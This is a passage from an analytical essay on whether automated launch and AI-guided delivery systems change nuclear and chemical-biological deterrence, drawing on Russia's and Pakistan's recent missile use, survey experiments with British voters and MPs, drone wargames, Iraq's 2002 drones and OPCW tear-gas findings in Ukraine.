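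Assurances that a weapon is conventional may not convince an adversary. The American B-1B bomber lost its nuclear role in 1994, and engineers later modified the fleet so that it could not carry nuclear weapons. In 2017 North Korea still described an exercise with B-1Bs as a "nuclear bomb dropping drill". That description may have been propaganda, but if North Korean officers believed it, a promise that a particular drone carried only conventional explosives would be even harder to believe, because the owner could not prove it while the drone was in the air.

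An attack known to be conventional could sometimes still prompt a nuclear response. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists ballistic missile attacks, as well as massive air attacks that cross the Russian border, among the conditions under which Russia could consider using nuclear weapons. In Kristensen and colleagues' translation, neither condition requires the approaching weapons to be nuclear. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, went further in November 2026, writing that massive non-nuclear attacks causing catastrophes would make a preventive nuclear strike possible (Cole (2026), in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*).

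Medvedev makes such threats regularly, and Kristensen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Russian military has changed its actual plans. Ukraine has sent large groups of drones into Russia without a nuclear reply. But the border-crossing condition would be awkward to apply to loitering weapons, since a hundred drones circling just outside Russia would not meet it until they turned and crossed the border.

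### Dual-capable missiles in Ukraine

States have fired many dual-capable missiles without any nuclear response. Russia has attacked Ukraine with Kh-101, Kalibr, Kinzhal, Kh-22 and Iskander missiles, all of which are dual-capable or have a nuclear version. Debris photographed in early 2026 confirmed that it had also used the nuclear-capable 9M729, the ground-launched cruise missile at the centre of the dispute that ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

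Russia has fired old Kh-55 cruise missiles after removing their nuclear warheads, according to British intelligence reports cited by Kristensen and colleagues. An observer who relied only on the type of missile could have mistaken them for nuclear-armed missiles.

On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the city of Dnipro. Ukraine's air force at first called it an intercontinental missile. *Conventionally Armed ICBM Concept Highlighted By Unprecedented Russian Missile Attack On Ukraine* (Trevithick, 2024) explains that it was a shorter-range weapon. It was still a type that could carry nuclear warheads. Russia had notified the United States shortly beforehand through their nuclear risk reduction channel. Russia has since fired more Oreshniks with conventional warheads, most recently in May 2026 (Defence Industry Europe).

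This record supports the optimists in the debate Acton describes. They argue that a government whose nuclear forces are not in danger has no rational reason to respond immediately to a small, uncertain attack. The pessimists reply that the government might mistake a small attack for the start of a large one, and that even a slight risk of nuclear war is too much.

But the war in Ukraine is only a weak test of the optimists' claim. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have responded with them whatever it believed about the missiles. The United States and its nuclear-armed allies were not the targets, and the Oreshnik warning shows that Russia saw some risk that they would misunderstand. After years of conventional attacks, observers also expect the next one to be conventional. That expectation has been right every time so far, but it would mislead them if Russia used a nuclear weapon.

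### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 come closer to a test, because both sides had nuclear weapons. India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan fired Fatah missiles in return. Neither government has announced a nuclear role for those weapons, although Acton notes that Pakistan may want others to think at least one of its conventional missiles is dual-capable. An Indian army video suggested that Pakistan had also fired a Shaheen, a nuclear-capable ballistic missile, but Pakistan denied it.

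Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said on television that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a BrahMos approaching the Nur Khan air base carried a nuclear warhead. He is a politician, and his account suited Pakistan's case that India had behaved recklessly, but it still suggests that payload ambiguity was a practical worry in a recent war.

Pakistan's restraint during those seconds is weak evidence of what a state would do with more time. If Acton's 2020 assessment still held, Pakistan could not have ordered a nuclear response before the missile landed. India normally stores its warheads separately from its launchers, though Kristensen and Korda think it may occasionally have begun to put some on high alert. A group of drones circling near Nur Khan for two days would have given Pakistan time to move or load its own weapons, and would have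 given India time to notice Pakistan doing so.

The number of missiles fired in these wars also makes the record look stronger than it is. The same few leaders make the decisions throughout a war, so its thousands of launches are not separate tests. By the arithmetic used for test flights, two wars without a nuclear response are compatible with a risk as high as 78 per cent in each. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but the evidence against it comes almost entirely from what people know about leaders and their fears, rather than from the number of launches. Neither war involved a nuclear-armed drone that could wait, change course and attack on a later order.

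## Whether removing people makes a nuclear threat more believable

Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons when Indian missiles were hitting its air bases, and most people would expect similar restraint from other governments. A leader who threatens a nuclear attack to gain something has to overcome that expectation. One proposal is to hand control to a machine so that the leader can no longer back out. The opposite view is that an uncrewed weapon makes a threat less believable because its owner risks no crew by sending it. Researchers have tested both ideas in surveys and wargames, though not with an AI-guided nuclear weapon.

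### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

A state that carries out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power can expect a nuclear attack in return. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is still fairly easy to believe, because the victim would have little left to lose. It is harder to believe that a government would accept its own country's ruin to protect an ally or keep land it had just seized. In *Out of the Loop*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recall that the French president Charles de Gaulle doubted the Americans would "trade New York for Paris".

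Two other political scientists, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. Sceptics cite the Kargil War of 1999 as one failure of nuclear coercion. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the new situation, but India fought to recover the ground.

Governments take some nuclear threats seriously even when a person would have to give the order. At one point in the war in Ukraine, American intelligence agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in the south collapsed.

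### Something left to chance

Schelling thought a leader could make a believable threat without promising to start a war on purpose. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict*. His example was two mountain climbers tied together. If one threatens to jump, the other will not believe it, since both would die. But if the first moves closer to the edge, both are more likely to fall, and the second may give in.

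In a made-up example, each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war, and a disputed territory is worth 10 to the challenger and 5 to the defender. The defender would rather give way than run a risk of war much above 5 per cent, while the challenger can tolerate a risk of up to about 10 per cent. The challenger could therefore win the territory by creating a 7 per cent risk of war, even though it would never choose a certain war. If the territory were worth more to the defender than to the challenger, the tactic would favour the defender.

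Another way to make a threat believable is to remove one's own ability to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible. The first is to bind oneself irrevocably. The others are to put up a forfeit, to leave the victim unsure what would be rational, and to seem or be irrational.

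Leaders can partly commit themselves to carrying out a threat by staking their reputation on it in public, putting their forces on high alert, or letting junior officers fire without further orders. In each case somebody still has to choose to fire. A computer would fire whenever its sensors detected what its programmers had told it to look for, whatever the consequences for its owner. This is why Schwartz and Horowitz expected automated launch to make threats more believable.

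Switching on a machine that is certain to fire is a dangerous bet for a leader. With the values above, the leader gains 10 if the other side gives way and loses 100 if it doesn't, so the bet is worth making only if the chance of the other side giving way is above 91 per cent (100 ÷ 110). Any risk of a malfunction raises that threshold.

### Estonia in 2030

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments, registering their predictions in advance. *Delegating Destruction* (2026) reports the experiments in their final form. The first, in September 2023, had 800 British participants, chosen by the survey company Prolific to match the census by age, sex and ethnicity.

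Participants read that it was 2030 and Russia, still under Putin, had invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. The war in Ukraine had ended in 2025, an assumption that events have since overtaken. The earlier paper, *Out of the Loop*, describes three versions of Putin's threat:

- **Ambiguous.** Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia and noted that Russia's radars and satellites could detect it. He did not mention nuclear weapons.
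- **Explicit, under human control.** Putin said Russia would immediately fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO did either of these things. He would make the final decision himself.
- **Explicit and automated.** Putin made the same threat but announced that Russia's AI systems would fire automatically if its early-warning systems detected the NATO attack. A computer would make the final decision.

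In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was switched on.

All 800 people read the ambiguous threat first. About half then read the version with human control, and half read the automated one. They estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether Britain should cross it by joining NATO attacks with missiles or strike aircraft.

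Automation made the threat more believable. On average, people who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the version under human control (*p* < 0.001, so a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if automation made no difference). They were also less willing to fight, with 20 per cent strongly opposed to crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the human-control version. Still, between 42 and 47 per cent of people supported crossing it, depending on the version. Voters do not make this decision directly, but that level of support would give little assurance to a leader who needed to be 91 per cent sure that Britain would give way.

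The second experiment, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might well have an override. Participants again found the automated threat more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for a general audience, puts the difference at more than 13 points for the British public, a figure that probably comes from this sample. The effect on people's willingness to back down was in the expected direction but no longer statistically significant.

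### What Members of Parliament thought

Public opinion matters because politicians pay attention to it. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) summarises a 2025 survey experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American government employees. Public support made participants more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a state without nuclear weapons. Still, politicians and officials would make the decision in a crisis, and they may reason differently from voters.

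In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz put their scenario to 117 Members of Parliament through the polling company YouGov. They used the milder wording of the second experiment. Because the group was small, every MP read all three threats, the ambiguous one first and the two explicit ones in random order. The table gives the MPs' average answers.

| Question | Ambiguous threat | Explicit, human control | Explicit, automated |
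|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO does not cross it | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs found the automated threat no more believable than the one under human control; the difference of 0.56 points was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated (*p* ≈ 0.02).

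Among 117 MPs, nine percentage points is a net change of about ten people. If the test was two-sided, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 17 percentage points, so the true effect could be trivial or quite large. On the full seven-point scale, the difference was only 0.18 points (*p* of about 0.04), and the interval barely excludes zero.

The next table shows how automation changed the answers in each experiment, compared with an explicit threat under human control.

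| Sample | Chance that Russia carries out the threat | Support for crossing the line | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No significant change | Higher |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No significant change | About 9 points lower | No significant change |

The disagreement between these results fits poorly with the theory of hand-tying, in which people back down because they believe the threat. People in the second public sample believed the automated threat more but did not clearly become more willing to back down. MPs became more willing to back down without clearly believing the threat more.

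Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can reason with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to something as unprecedented as an automated launch system. Both explanations are plausible, but the MPs weren't asked about either. The result could also be due to chance, given how few MPs took part.

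The wording of a threat also seems to matter more than whether it is automated. MPs' opposition to crossing the line rose by 0.56 points between the ambiguous threat and the automated one, and 0.39 of that came from making the threat explicit. A leader could apparently get most of the benefit by making an explicit threat, without building an automated system.

### Backlash and accidents

Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. In the first experiment, they made people see Russia as more threatening than the ambiguous threat did. They also made people more willing to raise defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automating the threat did not significantly increase any of these effects. Schwartz and Horowitz think this was partly because opinions were already so extreme after an explicit nuclear threat that they could not shift much further.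 They also point out that a rival's higher defence spending takes years to have an effect, while a leader in a crisis wants results at once.

Both public samples thought an automated system was more likely to fire by mistake, even if NATO stayed out of Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that this perceived risk could help the leader making the threat, because a frightened opponent may be more willing to back down.

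But giving way makes sense only if it lowers the risk, and a machine that might fire by mistake is dangerous whether or not NATO obeys. In the first experiment, automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 if it did not, so it hardly changed how much safer NATO would be by staying out. Among the MPs, staying out likewise reduced the average estimate by about 12 points under human control (38.5 minus 26.3) and by about 11 under automation (39.1 minus 28.2). Fear of accidents would be a better reason to give way if Russia promised to switch the system off in return.

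### Would anyone believe the machine was on?

In the experiments, intelligence agencies established whether the automated system existed. A real government would be much less certain. In a game of chicken, a driver can see the other throw a steering wheel out of the window, but a government can't see whether an enemy's program has a hidden override. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* points out that a state is unlikely to show its enemies the source code, since they might find a weakness in it. If automation helps a state get its way, the state also has a reason to pretend its system is automated.

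Soviet leaders claimed that their missiles would launch automatically long before this could have been true. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev warned that if the West sent tanks, "Our rockets will fly automatically". Schelling quoted the remark in *Arms and Influence*, and Athenarium reproduces it. Perimeter, the closest thing to such a system, came more than 25 years later.

A bluff can still work. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, quotes a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who carries explosives to keep the police away. The character explains that the explosives protect him only because other people believe he would set them off. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise think that an adversary need not be certain about an automated system, only worried enough to consider backing down.

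Leaders might also be too attached to their own power to give a machine control of nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz expect most leaders to refuse, though one who is losing a war or distrusts the army might agree.

Some evidence suggests that people in a simulated crisis are willing to automate. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear power in a territorial dispute, and the researchers randomly varied whether the team's own nuclear command system, or its rival's, was open to hacking. Teams with a vulnerable system tended to let lower commanders fire or to rely on automation. These players wanted to be sure they could still retaliate, not to frighten anyone into giving up territory. A state might therefore automate for defensive reasons and later find that it had a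 new way to threaten its neighbours.

### From automated launch to AI guidance

All three Estonia experiments tested automated launch rather than AI guidance, which starts after a person has given the order to fire. A missile's ability to steer itself around a radar station gives a rival who doubts that Putin would order a nuclear attack no more reason to believe he would.

Removing the crew could make a nuclear threat slightly more believable, because a crew might refuse an order to attack. But the main doubt is whether the leader would give the order. If a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the leader would order an attack and a 95 per cent chance that the crew would obey, the chance of an attack is 9.5 per cent. Without the crew, it rises to 10 per cent. Guidance that gets more weapons past the defences might have a larger effect, since a leader may be more willing to fire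 a weapon that is likely to arrive. However, it does not reduce the retaliation that makes the threat hard to believe.

A country that launches a weapon it cannot recall gives its enemy no reason to concede. In a game of chicken, by contrast, a driver who throws away the steering wheel does so while the other driver still has time to swerve. Suppose Russia launched a Poseidon torpedo at New York and then demanded that NATO leave Estonia. If Russia could not recall the torpedo, the Americans would gain nothing by agreeing, since it would arrive anyway. If Russia could recall it, it would have something to offer during the torpedo's 41-hour journey, but the Americans might hold out in the hope that Russia would lose its nerve and call the torpedo back.

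Being unable to recall a missile or drone might even weaken the threat to launch it. A leader who knows that the order is final has more reason to hesitate, and rivals may count on that hesitation.

The hand-tying effect of automated launch applies fully to an AI-guided weapon only if the weapon's own software starts the attack. An example would be a torpedo left on the seabed and programmed to strike if it detected a NATO fleet entering the Baltic. The findings about Estonia would then be directly relevant, but only because the torpedo would be an automated launch system with the computer inside the weapon.

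Schelling's argument about chance carries over more easily. Armed drones circling near a border could crash, stray or be hacked, and both sides would know it. Sending them out in a crisis would therefore raise the risk of unintended escalation, even if every drone needed a human order to attack. A leader who wanted to raise that risk might even find a poor safety record useful. The closest evidence on whether this would frighten anyone comes from the surveys' question about accidents, and it is mixed. The public thought a computer in charge of launch was more likely to make a mistake, but the MPs did not.

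### When nobody is aboard

A patrol can also show resolve because it puts people in danger. If an enemy shoots down a crewed bomber flying towards a disputed border, the crew will die and the state that sent them will be under great pressure to respond. The enemy knows this and may leave the bomber alone. Shooting down an uncrewed aircraft does not create the same pressure.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, explored the question through a wargame about a conventional conflict between forces with AI and autonomous systems. The researchers concluded that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones. They also thought, somewhat in tension with this, that allies might not see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment to their defense.

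Players in the RAND game signaled resolve and commitment by changing how much freedom their machines had to act alone. This was hand-tying with conventional weapons, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Because this was one exploratory game, it shows that such escalation can happen but not how often.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) compared crewed and uncrewed losses more systematically. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams to play American military planners. In the scenario, a fictional country, Katunia, had used a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over its neighbour Dakastan, an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was an MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had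 30 minutes to plan a response.

All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia, and none of the four that had lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the probability that those three would be exactly the teams that had lost a crew is 1 in 35. That is fairly strong evidence for such a small experiment.

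The players' discussions help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." The MC-12 also cost more, at about $17 million compared with $4 million for the Predator, but the teams that lost the MC-12 talked about the crew and never mentioned the money.

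Lin-Greenberg also asked 158 American officers to choose a response to the loss of an aircraft from five options, ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. This was true even when the pilot had survived, so deaths alone did not explain the difference.

Real cases fit the pattern that states retaliate less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million American naval drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if somebody had been aboard.

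Lin-Greenberg sees this restraint as good for stability because a crisis is less likely to escalate after the loss of a drone. But it is a weakness for a state that wants its patrols to deter rivals, who may be more willing to shoot if they expect a mild response. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players might be more prone to attack a rival's drones.

The drone teams still wanted to send a message, and three of the four planned to use aircraft to do so. One planned a show of force near the disputed region, another planned a second reconnaissance mission to demonstrate resolve, and a third planned to send fighter escorts with future drones. Officers evidently think of patrols as signals. But no opposing team took part, so we cannot tell from the games whether Katunia would have understood the message or taken a crewed patrol more seriously.

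The low cost of a drone may strengthen or weaken such a signal. A rival learns little about a state's resolve from a flight that the state could afford even if it were bluffing. But a threat that costs little to carry out is easier to believe, and Lin-Greenberg cites work suggesting that low-cost drones could help states threaten punishment for this reason. This argument applies much better to conventional attacks than to nuclear ones. The retaliation that would follow a nuclear attack far outweighs the price of the aircraft and the lives of two pilots, so removing the crew should make very little difference to whether the threat of a strike is believable.

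Having a crew aboard would matter more during a patrol, before anyone has ordered a strike. Even then, a nuclear-armed drone would differ greatly from an unarmed Predator, which one player called "a mostly disposable asset". If it were shot down, its owner would lose part of its ability to retaliate and a warhead, perhaps in waters where the other side could recover it. An enemy might shoot the drone down believing that nobody goes to war over a machine, while the owner might see the attack as the first move against its nuclear forces.

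## Chemical, biological and radiological payloads, and armed groups

The case for more survivable or better-guided nuclear weapons applies poorly to other weapons of mass destruction, for several reasons. One is that a nuclear-armed drone would be valuable mainly as part of a deterrent that rivals know about, whereas governments can seldom admit to having chemical or biological weapons.

### Weapons that deter poorly

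Biological weapons have long been called "the poor man's atomic bomb". In 2015 Seth Baum proposed non-contagious ones as a possible replacement for nuclear weapons, because they could threaten large populations without risking a nuclear winter. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons, replied in *The myth of biological weapons as the poor man's atomic bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015) that they would make a bad deterrent even without the legal and ethical objections.

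His first objection is that the effects of biological weapons are uncertain. They are delayed and variable, whereas a nuclear explosion does its damage at once and fairly predictably. States have little experience of using biological weapons and can't test them realistically without experimenting on people.

AI guidance could not reduce this uncertainty. If, for illustration, better guidance raised a weapon's chance of arriving from 50 to 90 per cent, a nuclear threat would become nearly twice as dependable. But the owner of a biological weapon may not know whether its chance of having the intended effect once it arrives is 10 or 90 per cent. Even with better guidance, the overall chance could then be anything from 9 to 81 per cent, a range so wide that a government could hardly stake its survival on the weapon.

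Koblentz also points out that a defender can protect people before, during and after a biological attack. Civilians are more exposed than soldiers, but a well-prepared country could still limit the harm, and an attacker who knows this can't be confident of inflicting unacceptable damage. Arms Control Association's *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* makes a similar contrast with nuclear weapons, against which meaningful defence is extremely difficult if not impossible. If a drone gets past air defences, a city has therefore lost most of its protection against a nuclear weapon, but it still has some protection against a chemical, biological or radiological one.

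The law creates a further difficulty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does the same for chemical weapons and also bans their use. It has 193 members, and the only UN member states outside it are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. The biological convention has no inspectorate, and Koblentz notes in an article for the website Rorotoko that biological weapons spread to more countries after the 1972 ban.

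A state that breaks either convention has to hide its weapons, and Koblentz thinks this undermines them as a deterrent. To make a threat believable, the state would have to admit to a crime and give some idea of what it had, and its enemy could then prepare. During the Cold War the superpowers could show off their missiles because seeing them did not help anyone survive an attack.

A single defector can expose an entire hidden biological programme. Koblentz cites two Soviet officials, Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, and Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran Iraqi weapons programmes and fled to Jordan in 1995. Missile submarines also depend on secrecy, but only about their positions, and an enemy who finds one still has to find the rest.

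Radiological weapons would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. No treaty is devoted to banning them, although the UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction covers them. Russia's Burevestnik missile could contaminate an area if it crashed, but with radioactive material from its engine, not from a radiological warhead. Howard (2016), an essay for the science and disarmament group British Pugwash, classes radiological weapons with chemical and biological ones and calls all three at best "unreliable, in-kind deterrents". An in-kind deterrent discourages an enemy only from using the same sort of weapon. The usual example is the Second World War, when Britain and Germany both held chemical weapons and neither used them against the other in battle, though fear of reprisal was probably only one reason.

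### Why Saddam Hussein valued them

Some leaders have disagreed with this assessment. Saddam Hussein and his advisers believed that such weapons had helped Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s, according to the Iraq Survey Group's findings as summarised by PBS (2004). The Washington Institute, an American think tank, says Saddam also believed the weapons had deterred the United States from marching on Baghdad in 1991, after it had driven his army out of Kuwait.

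Saddam's belief is good evidence of what he wanted, but not of what had deterred the Americans. The UN had authorised the American-led coalition to free Kuwait, not to overthrow him, and American leaders had other reasons to avoid occupying Iraq. Still, a weak state can find even a doubtful deterrent attractive, especially if it has no prospect of nuclear weapons.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein had also kept outsiders guessing about what weapons he possessed, mainly to deter Iran. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reports that until late 2002 many senior Iraqi officers were unsure whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In fact it had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war, as the survey group's leader, Charles Duelfer, told the Senate (Kerr, *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*).

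Iran did not attack, though nobody can show that the bluff deterred it. The United States invaded, and its main public justification was the suspicion of hidden weapons. An enemy has to fear retaliation from a state with a known nuclear arsenal, but it may decide to invade a state suspected of having chemical or biological weapons before those weapons become more dangerous.

Syria's experience in 2013 supports the same conclusion, because its chemical weapons made an American attack more likely. The government had long regarded them as a counterweight to Israel's nuclear arsenal. After a chemical attack near Damascus that August, the United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared a stockpile for destruction.

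### The Iraqi drones

Iraq's drones were a small part of the case for the 2003 war, but they are the best-documented example of a government misjudging what an uncrewed aircraft was for. In October 2002 the CIA published an assessment that Iraq was developing a drone which "most analysts believe is probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents". The agency added that Iraqi drones could threaten neighbouring countries, American forces in the Gulf and, if brought close enough, the United States itself. A British government dossier published a month earlier was more cautious, mentioning past Iraqi attempts to develop such drones but not presenting them as a major threat. *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, compares the two documents (Feickert, 2004).

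After the invasion, about 1,400 American, British and Australian staff of the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. Duelfer published the group's final findings in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004). The table compares them with the CIA's claims.

| Subject | CIA, October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group, September 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones in development | Probably for biological weapons | For reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
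| Earlier drone projects | No mention that Iraq had dropped them | One intended for chemical and biological weapons, ended in 1991; a second, probably with the same purpose, ended in 2001 |
| Scud-type missiles | Up to a few dozen hidden | No evidence that Iraq had kept any after 1991 |
| Missiles beyond the UN's 150-kilometre limit | In development | Confirmed |

The group found no new chemical, biological or nuclear payload for any Iraqi delivery system. UN inspectors came to a similar view of the drones in August 2004, according to the Arms Control Association's *More U.S. Claims on Iraq WMD Rebutted*. *The search for WMD*, a chapter of the British Iraq Inquiry's report, records that the former head of the Iraqi drone centre also denied that its aircraft were meant for chemical or biological weapons. He had a motive to deny this, but the physical evidence supported him.

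The CIA had grounds for suspicion. Iraq had planned to use drones for these weapons, and it had not fully declared some of its newer ones. One flew 500 kilometres in a test, more than three times the distance the UN allowed. The mistake was to infer the drones' payload from their range and from Iraq's history and secrecy. An American commission on the intelligence failures, whose findings the website OnTheIssues reproduces, called this "too much of an inferential leap, based on very little hard evidence". It also criticised the agencies for not telling policymakers how weak the evidence was.

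The claim about Iraq's drones of 2002 was wrong, but a government had some reason to worry about Iraq in ten years' time. Duelfer's group judged that Saddam wanted to rebuild long-range delivery systems, potentially for weapons of mass destruction. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, another part of the group's report, he meant to get UN sanctions lifted while preserving the ability to restart the weapons programmes.

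Nobody alleged that these aircraft used AI. But long-range drones that can navigate themselves are becoming common, and most will have ordinary military or civilian uses. Analysts will therefore be able to infer even less about an owner's plans from a drone's range and navigation than they could in 2002. American analysts guessed wrong about Iraq's drones after years of studying them on the ground, and a defender watching a missile in flight has only minutes to guess what it carries.

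### Tear gas in Ukraine

In Ukraine the inspectors have physical evidence of a banned use of chemicals, but they have confirmed only one agent, the tear gas CS. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may use CS to control riots but not as a method of warfare, so it counts as a chemical weapon when used on a battlefield.

In May 2024 the OPCW called Russia's and Ukraine's accusations against each other "insufficiently substantiated" (The Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog*). Ukraine then asked it to examine specific incidents. OPCW (2024) gives the results for the first, OPCW (2025) covers three more, and OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) covers a fifth. All five incidents took place near the front line in the Dnipropetrovsk region.

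| Published | Date of incident | Where laboratories found CS or related compounds |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 20 September 2024 | A grenade and nearby soil |
| February 2025 | 2, 12 and 14 October 2024 | Grenades, soil and vegetation |
| June 2025 | 28 February 2025 | Grenades, soil and vegetation, with a very low level on the remains of a drone |

Two laboratories tested the samples separately each time. Ukrainian officials had collected the samples, which weakens the evidence, but the inspectors checked the records, interviewed witnesses and concluded that nobody had broken the chain of custody. The inspectors did not say who had used the gas.

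In November 2026, Ukraine sent OPCW members a report blaming Russian troops for the September 2024 incident, based partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Ukraine's investigation was the first to link the gas to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Ukraine also alleges about 14,000 similar incidents since 2022, but the inspectors have not confirmed that figure.

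Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the Telegram post a fabrication from a defunct channel (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). Two days earlier he had told the OPCW's annual conference that Russia regularly supplies evidence of Ukrainian forces using riot-control agents and other toxic chemicals, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported. The inspectors' three reports do not confirm that allegation either. Officials from 34 countries and the European Union have sided with Ukraine and want the OPCW to identify those responsible (Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, 2026).

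Whoever used the gas was apparently seeking an advantage in trench fighting and had no wish to advertise it, so these incidents don't involve deterrence in the nuclear sense. They also provide no evidence about AI guidance, since the drone in the third report was an FPV model, which a pilot normally steers. They do show how long it takes to assign blame. Inspectors have the grenade, but more than two years after the September 2024 incident, the two governments still dispute who was responsible.

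### Armed groups and punishment

A government can threaten to punish an attacker only if it can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. Armed groups often meet neither condition. They may have no cities or industry to target, and some welcome retaliation because it brings them recruits.

The OPCW can assign blame for chemical attacks when its members authorize it to. A team it set up to investigate attacks in Syria found that both government forces and the armed group Islamic State had used chemical weapons, according to a news report carried by Virgin Radio Dubai. Islamic State was already at war with the Syrian government and an American-led coalition, so a threat to bomb it would have done little more to deter it. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo carried out a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 even though its leaders, whom Japan hanged in 2018, lived in the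 country and could expect to be caught.

The threat of punishment may still deter some armed groups. These examples can't rule that out, because an attack that a threat prevented leaves no record. Islamic State governed cities at its height and had more to lose than a small sect, and a group that depends on a foreign government may hold back if that government fears retaliation. But Wohlstetter and Schelling built their theories for states with arsenals and populations to protect, and first-strike stability means very little when one side has no second-strike force and may not want one.

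Denying armed groups the means to attack, or limiting the harm they can do, looks more promising than threatening to punish them. Governments can keep materials and equipment out of a group's hands, which is the aim of export controls and of UN Security Council Resolution 1540. They can also prepare hospitals and protect the public. Chemical and biological weapons are a poor deterrent for a state because its adversaries can protect themselves, and the same kind of protection helps a government facing an armed group.

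So far, the public evidence of armed groups using AI to develop missiles concerns conventional weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a group in northern Yemen used the company's Claude models to help develop missiles, though Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

An armed group can also start a conflict between nuclear powers without any weapon of mass destruction. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and two weeks later the two countries were firing missiles at each other. If a group attacked with a drone, investigators would have no gunmen to identify, and the victims' government might have to decide before anyone had examined the wreckage whether a neighbour had sent it.

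## What existing rules cover and what bans are proposed

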